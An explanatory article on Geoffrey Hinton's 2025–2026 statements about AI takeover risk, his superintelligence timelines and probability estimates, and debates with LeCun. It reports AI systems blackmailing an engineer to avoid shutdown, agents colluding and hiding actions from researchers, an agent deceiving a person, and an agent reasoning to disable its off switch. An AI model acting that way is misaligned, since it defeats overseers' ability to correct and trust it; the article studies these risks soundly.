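# Geoffrey Hinton's April 2025 CBS interview on the risk of an AI takeover

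## The interview and Hinton's changing timeline for superintelligence

On 26 April 2025, the American television programme CBS Saturday Morning broadcast an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, about the future of artificial intelligence. Hinton told the CBS journalist Brook Silva-Braga that there was "sort of" a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems would take control from humans, and that AI much more intelligent than people could well arrive within ten years.

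Hinton's opinion carries weight because he worked on neural networks for decades before the technology industry adopted them. These computer models, which underlie almost all of today's AI, consist of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify common objects from thousands of photographs, and Google later bought the company he had founded, according to Business Post's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of immediate danger*. He left Google in the spring of 2023, after more than a decade there, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. In a telephone interview just after the news, available on Nobel Prize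 Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* page, he hoped the award might make people take his fears more seriously. His authority comes from understanding how these systems work and backing them early, not from a record of predicting when things will happen, and his own predicted dates have changed considerably.

### The April 2025 interview

Silva-Braga recorded the conversation earlier that April at the Toronto offices of Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, according to CBS (2025). The two had first sat down together in March 2023. CBS released the new interview as a short broadcast piece, a full-length video and an article, CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, which includes only a few quotations. PPC Land, a news site for the online advertising trade, printed the longest set of quotations, but it should be used with some care because the site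 misdates the Nobel Prize to 2023 and credits Hinton with a remark about never having seen a protest over AI that sounds more like the interviewer's. Nolan (2025) quotes some of the same passages for Fortune in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, and the wording there closely matches PPC Land's.

Hinton hoped AI would improve medicine and education. A family doctor using AI could take in and remember a patient's genome, every test result and the relatives' histories. AI tutors could help people learn three or four times as fast because they would know what a student had failed to understand, which would be "bad news for universities but good news for people", as Nolan quotes him. He also expected better materials for renewable energy, and productivity gains in almost any company that wants to predict things from data. He had become more pessimistic about jobs. He thought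 call-centre workers, lawyers, journalists and accountants now had reason to worry, and that the gains would go to the extremely rich while the less well-off worked three jobs. He compared AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to kill its owner, and accused the big companies of lobbying against regulation and neglecting safety research. He had spread his savings over several banks in case of AI-powered cyberattacks. He said he talked mainly about AI taking over because people had thought it was science fiction, not because he ranked it above the other threats, and that he found it very hard to take seriously himself.

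Much of the coverage confuses terms that need to be kept separate to make sense of Hinton's dates. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. An AI agent takes actions, such as using software or websites, rather than only answering questions. A takeover means that AI systems take control away from humans, whether or not humans survive. Extinction, the death of all humans, is one possible result of a takeover.

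### The dates from 2023 to 2025

Since 2023, Hinton has given many estimates of when very capable AI will arrive. The right-hand column below converts each one to calendar years, counting from the year he gave it.

| Occasion | Hinton's answer | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | General-purpose AI in 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| October 2023, CBS's 60 Minutes | Good chance that chatbots can reason better than people in five years | About 2028 |
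| 2024 | Superintelligence in 5 to 20 years | 2029 to 2044 |
| April 2025, CBS | Superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044, good chance by 2035 |
| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| May 2026, Sana AI Summit | AI beyond the best mathematicians within a decade | By 2036 |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | Perhaps 10 years or less | By 2036 |

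In March 2023 Silva-Braga suggested to Hinton that AI might take off before anyone was ready. Hinton replied that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked whether five years was silly, he said he would not completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". In the same conversation he said that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". That October, CBS News reported that he had told 60 Minutes there was a good chance that models like ChatGPT might reason better than people within five years. This was a narrower forecast, since reasoning is only part of what people do with their minds, and it is the first of his forecasts to fall due.

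By 2024 Hinton was estimating that superintelligence would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and in April 2025 he said 4 to 19. Both ranges run from 2029 to 2044, so the new one is not the significant acceleration that PPC Land presented it as. The unusual numbers 4 and 19 are what a person would get by subtracting one year from the earlier estimate. PPC Land printed the new range and CBS News left it out of its article, but its consistency with what Hinton had said the year before is a reason to trust it.

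In April 2025, Hinton newly emphasized the early part of the range, saying there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". It is hard to tell how much weight he gave those years. If someone spread their belief evenly over the fifteen years from 2029 to 2044, six of those years would fall before 2035, and the chance of superintelligence by then would be 6/15, or 40%. Plenty of people would call that a good chance. So the phrase may mean that Hinton had come to lean towards the early dates, or it may add almost nothing to the range he already had.

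The comparison with 2023 is shakier because Hinton did not strictly separate general-purpose AI from superintelligence. His outer estimate in 2023 was twenty years, which gives 2043, within a year of the far end of his 2025 range. Taken literally, his forecast accelerated a great deal, since the 2023 date was for general-purpose AI and superintelligence is much harder to build. But in the 2023 interview Silva-Braga used "AGI" for a system "so much smarter than us", which is closer to superintelligence, and Hinton answered without correcting him. In 2025, Nolan's Fortune article wrongly reported the ten-year answer as a prediction about AGI, which would be a noticeably milder forecast than the one in PPC Land's account.

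In August 2025 Hinton again gave a range of 5 to 20 years. Counted strictly, this moves both ends a year later, to 2030 and 2045. That doesn't show that he changed his mind, because a one-year shift is far smaller than the uncertainty he is trying to express. He seems to use "five to twenty" loosely, to mean fairly soon but at a date nobody knows.

### Why he thinks progress has sped up

Hinton said in April 2025 that AI had developed "even faster than I thought", and he pointed to agents and models that reason in writing. Agents worried him because they "can do things in the world", which is more about how much harm AI could do than about how soon superintelligence will come.

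Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, bears directly on the timeline. A language model predicts each word from the words so far. Older models went straight to the answer, while newer ones first write out their reasoning and then use that text to predict what follows. This can turn a problem that is too hard to solve in one step into a series of easier steps, and it gives the model a chance to catch earlier mistakes. Hinton thought this settled an old dispute. Researchers from what he called old-fashioned AI had claimed that neural networks could not reason properly without a logical framework, and he said "they were just utterly wrong".

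*The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Hinton's remarks at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026, where he explained how AI models might keep improving despite the limited supply of human writing to learn from. He cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which began by copying expert moves and became far stronger once it generated its own training data. An AI can do the same in mathematics by proposing conjectures, testing them and learning from the failures. For language models in general, he suggested using contradictions. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, either a belief or a step in the reasoning must be wrong, and training can push the model to remove the contradiction without any new human text. Hinton thought that models could get "hugely smarter" this way, and said that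 Demis Hassabis, a fellow Nobel laureate, agreed.

The argument is strongest for mathematics, where a proof either holds or fails and software can often check it. In other fields, a contradiction shows that some belief is wrong but not which one, so a model could become consistent by giving up the true belief and keeping the false one. Hinton's mechanism makes fast progress quite likely in closed, checkable fields, but it gives less reason to expect the same pace in fields such as law or management.

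He also came to stress the use of AI to build AI. In September 2026, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in a joint paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones (Stan, *The window for action may close*, The Next Web, 2026). Hinton had used AI for a small piece of research himself. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with OpenAI's GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The same work used to take about a week. Hinton still had to choose the problem and judge what the results meant.

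### The statements of 2026

In several interviews in 2026, Hinton clearly expected AI to surpass human intelligence, though he was not always clear about when. In the spring he appeared on the Big Technology Podcast, whose hosts summarised his view that superintelligence may arrive sooner than many expect. At the Sana summit he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. He thought matching an Einstein would take longer, "maybe not in the next few years" but perhaps within twenty. Lichtenberg also wrote that Hinton, then 78, expected AI to surpass human intelligence in his lifetime.

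The BBC Newsnight interview of 9 September 2026 is harder to interpret. Hinton said that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or even less, and that others expected it much sooner. It is unclear what he meant by "it". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, had been asking about the chance that AI kills everyone, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) highlighted his answer on extinction. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, accordingly treated the shrinking numbers as the time within which a catastrophe could happen.

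Hinton more probably meant superintelligence. He started from 30 to 50 years, which he has long given as his old estimate for AI getting "smarter than people", a remark quoted in Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*. He is unlikely to have reused that number for a different event. If he meant catastrophe, he would also be more alarmed than his other statements suggest, because the kind of takeover he describes requires superintelligence first. On either reading, his account of his past estimates doesn't quite match the record, since the ranges he gave in 2024 and 2025 began at four or five years, not ten. The main change since April 2025 is in the latest date he allows for, which was 2044 then and about 2036 on Newsnight.

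Two shorter figures appeared in October. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the Guardian "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" that people are creating, and 虎嗅网 gives his estimate of the time left to prepare regulation and safety testing as perhaps one or two years. These are deadlines for preparing, not predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. Two years to prepare and ten years to superintelligence can both be true, because a government that needs years to set up a regulator has to start well before the technology exists.

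The Guardian had also asked him about Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang had some grounds for this, since Hinton said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and it did not replace them. But it is too early to judge Hinton's dates for superintelligence, because none of them has passed. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. This is not a very good answer, because he had by then been giving ranges in years for more than three years. He made a better point in the same interview, saying that a few years earlier most people had found the idea of AI agents escaping their limits and communicating among themselves far-fetched, and now "it's all happened".

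At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Hinton conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He then gave the stage to Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and who sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Before meeting European leaders in Dublin on 13 November, Hinton said that he had been telling people it might happen within 10 years, and then heard Christiano say it might be 18 months, which he found frightening. The Danish newspaper B.T. carried the remark under a headline in which the Nobel laureate warns that AI will kill us in three years (Sanganee, 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*), but nothing the article quotes from Hinton supports that, and the short dates were Christiano's. In Dublin, where Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers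 of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) lists him alongside the head of the French AI company Mistral, Hinton gave a conditional warning that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*).

Hinton's dates have the clearest support in mathematics. Lichtenberg reported that on the morning of Hinton's talk at the Sana summit, an AI had proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's using a field nobody had thought to apply to it. Hinton saw this as a landmark. It is the sort of result one would expect from his argument about closed, checkable fields, and it came at the start of the decade he allowed.

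Some forecasters have put superintelligence earlier than Hinton does. "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in the same month as the CBS interview, places its arrival around the end of 2027, while the earliest year in Hinton's April 2025 range was 2029. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, the same loop that Hinton and his co-authors warned about in September 2026. Hinton has not adopted so early a date, and in November his estimate was still ten years.

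## The tiger cub comparison and the argument behind it

Hinton told CBS that "the best way to understand it emotionally" is to think of people as the owners of a "really cute tiger cub". CBS News quotes him as saying that "unless you can be very sure that it's not gonna want to kill you" once it has grown up, "you should worry". He thought most people had not grasped what was coming, and the comparison makes the danger easy to feel. It does not show that AI is dangerous, so the case for worrying depends on an argument that Hinton gave partly in the CBS interview and partly elsewhere.

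### The argument from unequal intelligence

Put together from his various interviews, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Companies and countries are competing, so it is very unlikely that nobody will build such an AI.
3. Nobody can yet be sure what it will want.
4. Less intelligent things rarely control much more intelligent ones.

Hinton concludes that we should worry unless we can be sure the AI won't want control. For this argument, an AI wants control if it reliably acts in ways that would get it control, whether or not it has feelings. The conclusion is weaker than a prediction that AI will take over. Showing that a takeover is unlikely doesn't refute it, because people reasonably worry about unlikely disasters when the stakes are high enough.

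Hinton expects AI to surpass people partly because many copies of the same neural network can each study different data and then average what they have learned. He explained this at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He said a person passes on about 100 bits of information in a sentence, while a model with a trillion weights, the numbers it learns in training, can share trillions of bits. That ratio of at least ten billion overstates the advantage, since many of those bits will add little new information.

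Yann LeCun, Hinton's best-known opponent on this subject and then Meta's chief AI scientist, also expects AI to match or surpass people in nearly all domains. He said so at the same summit a day earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). But he thinks it will take a new kind of system, because language models cannot plan properly or understand the physical world. Hinton replied that language models were improving in all these areas. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, brought up a paper by Apple researchers in which reasoning models broke down as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton answered that a person who gives up on a very hard problem may be bad at reasoning but can still reason.

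Hinton said in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that he saw no chance of people stopping AI development. The United States and China each fear losing a race to the other. He does expect some cooperation, because no government wants AI to take over. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that in Shanghai later that July, he suggested that countries do their own research on making AI beneficial and share the results. Such cooperation is compatible with his premise, which only requires that someone keeps building more capable systems.

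The uncertainty about what goals AI will have comes from how companies train it. Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended" (quoted by Field). A model that people reward for good ratings may learn to help them or may learn to get good ratings, and its answers can look the same either way. Hinton has also given a less convincing reason, which is that people's values conflict. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), an interview from December 2025, quotes him comparing alignment with human values to drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. People's values do conflict, but hardly anyone wants AI to kill or rule them, and Hinton's own hopes for international cooperation rely on that agreement.

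Hinton supports his claim about control mostly by challenging people to think of counterexamples. PPC Land quotes him as telling CBS that "with a big gap in intelligence", there are very few cases in which the more intelligent side isn't in charge. The less intelligent side is in charge in plenty of cases where the gap is small, as voters and politicians show. But those cases don't tell us much about a gap like the one between an adult and a three-year-old, the comparison Hinton used in Shanghai to describe our position relative to AI.

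Hinton thinks the main way a more intelligent AI would escape control is by persuading people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had suggested that people could always keep a kill switch. Hinton told Zhao that a much smarter AI would convince whoever was in charge of the switch that using it would be a terrible mistake. He argued that cutting the AI off from everything except conversation wouldn't help either, because Donald Trump did not enter the Capitol himself on 6 January 2021 and only had to talk.

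### How an AI without malice could come to want control

An AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, which are aims it adopts because they help with the goal its users gave it. Hinton's example is someone travelling from Switzerland to North America, who first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task. Hinton named two of them at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025: to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). An agent can't finish its work if it is switched off, and more control makes most work easier. At the AI for Good summit, Hinton first called the aim of staying alive a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself because the AI would have worked out that it needed to survive.

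Suppose an agent cares only about delivering a parcel, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the off switch alone gives it a 95% chance of success, and disabling the switch makes success certain, so an agent that maximises its chance of delivery will disable it. If the agent scores 1 for a delivery and its designers subtract 0.1 for touching the switch, disabling it is worth 0.9 and leaving it alone is worth 0.95, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.8, and the agent will disable it despite the penalty. Real AI models don't follow one score this consistently, so the calculation shows a pressure on their behaviour but can't predict what any particular model will do.

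Hinton gave a more dramatic example in a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, which Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He imagined people asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that they probably did not mean for it to kill them.

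The easily overlooked second half of the example makes the story much less frightening. More intelligence removes the misunderstanding, but it doesn't make the AI care about people. Hinton said the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being. He expected an AI much smarter than people to often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". A very benevolent one would push people aside only when it had to.

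The argument supports a takeover better than it supports extinction, because control is useful for nearly every goal, while killing people is useful only if they are in the way. Hinton sometimes makes the same distinction. He told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that if a superintelligent AI saw people as an obstacle to getting what it wanted, "it could easily get rid of us" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

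### How AI differs from a tiger

A tiger cub grows into a predator however kindly its owner treats it, because it inherits its drives. Training shapes an AI's drives, and developers can choose what their models learn from and what to reward, which weakens the comparison. Hinton thinks they should make more use of that choice. He told Zhao that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, yet companies train models on nearly all the text they can get. He also said that choosing the text more carefully would not solve the whole problem.

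The tiger cub comparison exaggerates in one respect, since it suggests an animal that is bound to become dangerous, and nobody knows how AI will turn out. Hinton's argument still holds, because he only says that we should worry unless we can be very sure AI won't be dangerous. Someone raising an animal of an unknown species has less reason to expect the worst than a tiger's owner does, but still can't be very sure the animal will be safe.

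The comparison also leaves out intelligence, which is the main subject of the argument. A grown tiger is dangerous because it is strong, but people can still keep it in a cage because they are smarter. If Hinton is right about persuasion, a superintelligent AI could talk someone into opening the cage, which would make the situation worse than the one he describes.

In Shanghai, Hinton said that someone with a pet tiger can either train it not to attack or eliminate it, but that "for AI, we have no way to eliminate it". According to TMTPost, his reason was that AI is too useful in fields such as health care, education and climate science. Because many rivals are building AI, one developer giving it up would also change very little. That leaves training AI not to attack, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

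Hinton had already extended the comparison at the AI for Good summit earlier that month, where he called AI "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you". He was referring to a test in which a model saw emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair and was about to switch it off. The model threatened to reveal the affair. Thompson asked whether people could raise the most powerful cub to protect them from the others. Hinton later made a similar proposal, that international research institutes should work out how to make the most powerful AIs benevolent so that they could control the malevolent ones built by bad actors, "because we won't be able to".

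### LeCun's objection and Hinton's reply

LeCun thinks that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination "than horns do". Humans link the two because they descend from primates whose intelligence helped them win status. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same complaint. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as writing that these fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

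This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must be ambitious, but Hinton doesn't think that. He said in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things", and LeCun and Zador would presumably agree. He claims that an agent pursuing almost any goal will find control useful, and an agent can discover this without an instinct for control. The absence of natural selection removes one source of power-seeking, but the subgoal argument never relied on that source. Researchers call the argument "instrumental convergence". LeCun and Zador's article led to a long exchange about it with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, collected in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

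LeCun has a stronger argument about design. He wants to build what he calls objective-driven AI, which could only pursue the objective people give it, within guardrails it cannot break. In the parcel example, the designers would make it impossible for the agent to touch the switch, so it wouldn't matter how much the agent stood to gain from touching it. He compares this work to the decades of engineering that made jet engines reliable, and he expects there to be enough time for it because he thinks AI will reach the level of a rat or a cat before it reaches ours.

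If someone built such a system and its guardrails covered every dangerous action, Hinton's worry would largely disappear. But such guardrails are hard to specify. A rule against touching the switch doesn't stop an agent from persuading someone else to guard it. LeCun admitted at the summit that designing the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thought it was feasible. He also said that current language models lack this design, since their only objective comes from the prompt, which is a very weak specification. His assurance therefore applies to machines he hopes to build, not to the agents companies are already making from language models.

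In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun, by then chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He thought AI mostly reproduced existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software is awkward for his argument, because AI agents have caused the most alarming incidents there.

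### The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

The blackmail test is the incident from 2025 that Hinton mentions most. He finds it frightening because nobody trained the model to blackmail anyone. The test does show a model acting to prevent its own shutdown. But the model had been shown both the threat and a way to stop it, and it may have been following a familiar plot from stories in its training data. Hinton said that it had learned the behaviour from text on the internet. A real engineer being blackmailed would care little whether the model had reasoned its way to blackmail or copied it, but the difference matters for the subgoal argument, which is that agents will work such things out even in situations no story has covered.

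The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to explain away because it happened outside a staged test. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a coordinated attack on the company, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In Hinton's reading, as reported by Ma, the agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but they also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from the human researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some from after it had added safeguards. At the Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano described a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. When a person stood in the way of its task, the agent deceived him and invented a second user to back it up.

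LeCun blames these incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an AI during training and tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A leak explains how agents got out but not why they deceived people, which is behavior we would expect from Hinton's argument.

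The incidents support the claim that agents can adopt harmful subgoals without malice, and they show that developers cannot yet be sure what their systems will do. They are much weaker evidence that AI will seek lasting power, because the agents were pursuing limited tasks and people eventually found out what they had done. In the Hugging Face case, the assigned task already involved attacking software. The incidents also cannot settle whether people could control something far more intelligent than themselves, since none of these agents was superintelligent. Still, it is discouraging that they got past their developers' controls.

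### The mother and the baby

Hinton allows one exception to his rule about intelligence and control. At Ai4 in August 2025, he said that a mother "being controlled by her baby" was the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He told Zhao that a huge amount of evolution had gone into this arrangement. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. Technology executives imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant who does the work while they take the credit. Hinton thought this was hopeless and that people should accept that they would be the babies.

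LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun's guardrails would include empathy, submission to humans, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Both men think developers should build the right drives in from the start, but LeCun wants people to stay in charge. Hinton has given up on that, and his proposed AI would be like a mother, who does not submit to her baby.

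The example is also weaker than Hinton makes it sound. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning because she cares about it, but she decides nearly everything else, including where they live, what it eats and whether it sees a doctor. If AI mothers ran the world, that would still be a takeover, although a kind one. The proposal is a plan for surviving superintelligence, and it does little to keep humans in control.

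Nobody knows how to build such an instinct. If AI has no wish to dominate because it didn't evolve by natural selection, as LeCun and Zador argue, then it has no maternal love for the same reason, and developers would have to create in a few years what evolution produced over a very long time. An AI might also rewrite its own code and stop caring. Hinton expects a caring AI to refuse to do this, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to switch off their maternal instincts because they know that their children would suffer. If one went rogue anyway, the other AI mothers would have to control it. But an AI that cared about something slightly different would have just as good a reason to protect its own values from change, so developers would need to get the instinct right before the AI became powerful enough to stop them from correcting it.

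## What the 10 to 20% estimate means

The tiger cub argument gives people a reason to worry, but it doesn't produce a probability. Hinton first told CBS that the probability that AI systems will "get much smarter than us and then just take control away from us" was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", as Nolan quotes him. He thought pretty much all the experts could agree on that. He then said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" that there is "sort of" a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over, though he added that this was just a "wild guess".

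### Takeover or extinction, and by when

Journalists often treat Hinton's probabilities as one running estimate, but he has attached similar numbers to different events and periods.

| Occasion | Hinton's answer | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences | None |
| 2024 | Above 50% by his own reasoning, 10 to 20% after allowing for other views | "The existential threat" | None |
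| December 2024, BBC | 10 to 20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025, CBS | 10 to 20%, a "wild guess" | Takeover | None |
| July 2025, AI for Good summit | About 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years |
| December 2025, CNN | 10 to 20% | Takeover | "Eventually" |
| August 2026, CNN | 10 to 20%, again a "wild guess" | Societal collapse, in Axios's wording | None |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% is not unreasonable, 1% would be silly | AI kills everyone | 10 years, from the claim he was discussing |
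| 13 October 2026, the Guardian | 10 to 20% | Extinction | Coming decades |
| 21 October 2026, El País headline | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | None |

In March 2023, Silva-Braga had already asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%, then settled on "not inconceivable". Two years later he gave a range of 1 to 99%, which is almost as wide. His first specific figure, about 10%, also dates from 2023, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

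Hinton's estimate rose only slightly in December 2024, though The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented 10 to 20% as a worsening of his forecast. Asked on BBC Radio 4's Today programme whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance, he answered "Not really", and then gave the new range. When the guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that he was going up, Hinton said, "If anything." The old figure is the bottom of the new range, and both are guesses, so it would be odd to read much into the small difference.

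The change from takeover to extinction is more important. Extinction through a takeover can't be more likely than a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 15% and half of all takeovers would kill everyone, the chance of extinction that way is 7.5%. Yet Hinton has used much the same figure for both. At the AI for Good summit, Thompson suggested a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, and Hinton agreed, "more or less". Digital Watch's transcript makes clear that they meant extinction, since they agreed that this was a 20% chance of the tiger eating everybody, not a certainty of it eating a fifth of us. That December, Hinton again spoke of a takeover in a CNN interview with Jake Tapper, transcribed in sozai.app's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*. Taken literally, these answers would mean that nearly every takeover ends in extinction.

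Hinton doesn't believe that an AI in charge would necessarily be bad for people, since the motherly AI he hopes for would be in charge too. If every loss of control counted, his figure ought to be well above 20%, because he expects superintelligence to arrive and thinks people are unlikely to stay in control of it. The number makes more sense as the chance that things go badly for people, with a hostile AI taking over and perhaps killing everyone. Even then, it is unclear whether he includes disasters that people start. On Newsnight he mentioned cyberattacks and deadly viruses designed by AI, according to 凤凰网, and a human attacker could use AI for either.

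He has also left it unclear whether the figure assumes that superintelligence arrives. Fortune has reported it as the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists, but he told CBS it was the chance that AI both gets much smarter than us and then takes control. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, a 10 to 20% chance of both means a 12.5 to 25% chance of a takeover once it is here. This correction is small when the estimate has no deadline, but a deadline can make it large. Suppose superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within ten years and AI can't kill everyone without it. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years then means a 20% chance if superintelligence arrives in that time.

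The CBS figure had no deadline, and CBS News reported it as the risk that AI will "eventually" take control. If the risk is the same every year, a total probability *p* over *n* years means a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). A total of 10 to 20% is therefore about 0.35 to 0.74% a year over 30 years, but about 1.0 to 2.2% a year over 10 years. With the 30-year deadline, the chance of disaster in the first ten years is 3.5 to 7.2%. So if Hinton meant 10% within ten years on Newsnight, he had become more pessimistic, although the number looks like the low end of his usual range.

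A constant yearly risk is a poor model of what Hinton fears, because the danger should be tiny while AI is too weak to take over and then rise steeply around the arrival of superintelligence. The total risk therefore depends mostly on whether developers have learned to make AI safe by then. An earlier arrival raises it only by giving them less time. This could explain why his estimate has barely changed although he now expects superintelligence sooner. He may also just be repeating a figure that people remember.

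The 1% in El País doesn't fit Hinton's other statements. Alpañés (2026) wrote *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* from the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, where Hinton was appearing. In the headline, Hinton calls himself "not a doomer" and gives "a 1% chance it will destroy us". The headline of the Spanish version, *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (El País, 2026), has the same number, so the English one isn't a typo. Six weeks earlier he had called 1% silly, and eight days earlier he had stood by 10 to 20%. "Destroy us" sounds like extinction, which should be less likely than a takeover, but the Newsnight question was also about everyone dying. He may have had a shorter period in mind, or changed his mind, or the newspaper may have misheard 10 as 1. The headline isn't enough to tell which, and it is weak grounds for replacing a range he had given repeatedly for two years.

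### His own estimate and the adjusted one

In 2024 Hinton said his own estimate of the risk was above 50%. He usually gave 10 to 20% instead because other people thought the risk was lower, and that range took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. Both figures are accurate quotations of Hinton. Newspapers mostly use the lower range, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him on the 50%.

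Adjusting an estimate like this is reasonable when other people have thought about the same question and have no obvious reason to be worse at it. It can also change the estimate a lot. Suppose, with made-up inputs, that Hinton's own estimate is 50%, that everyone else he respects says 5%, and that he takes a weighted average. If *w* is the weight he gives to his own view, the result is 50*w* + 5(1 − *w*). He gets 10% if *w* is one ninth (11%) and 20% if *w* is one third (33%). If everyone counts equally, he is averaging his view with those of eight colleagues to get 10%, or two colleagues to get 20%. Either weight is modest for someone who has worked on neural networks for most of his life.

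The 50% figure reflects how far the tiger cub argument has convinced Hinton. The 10 to 20% is his best guess at the actual risk and already allows for the doubts of people like LeCun, so averaging it with LeCun's view would count LeCun twice. Hinton's agreement with Musk is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Musk's opinion may be one of those Hinton took into account. Hinton gave CBS the same range as in 2024, so he had probably made the same adjustment.

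### How many experts accept more than 1%

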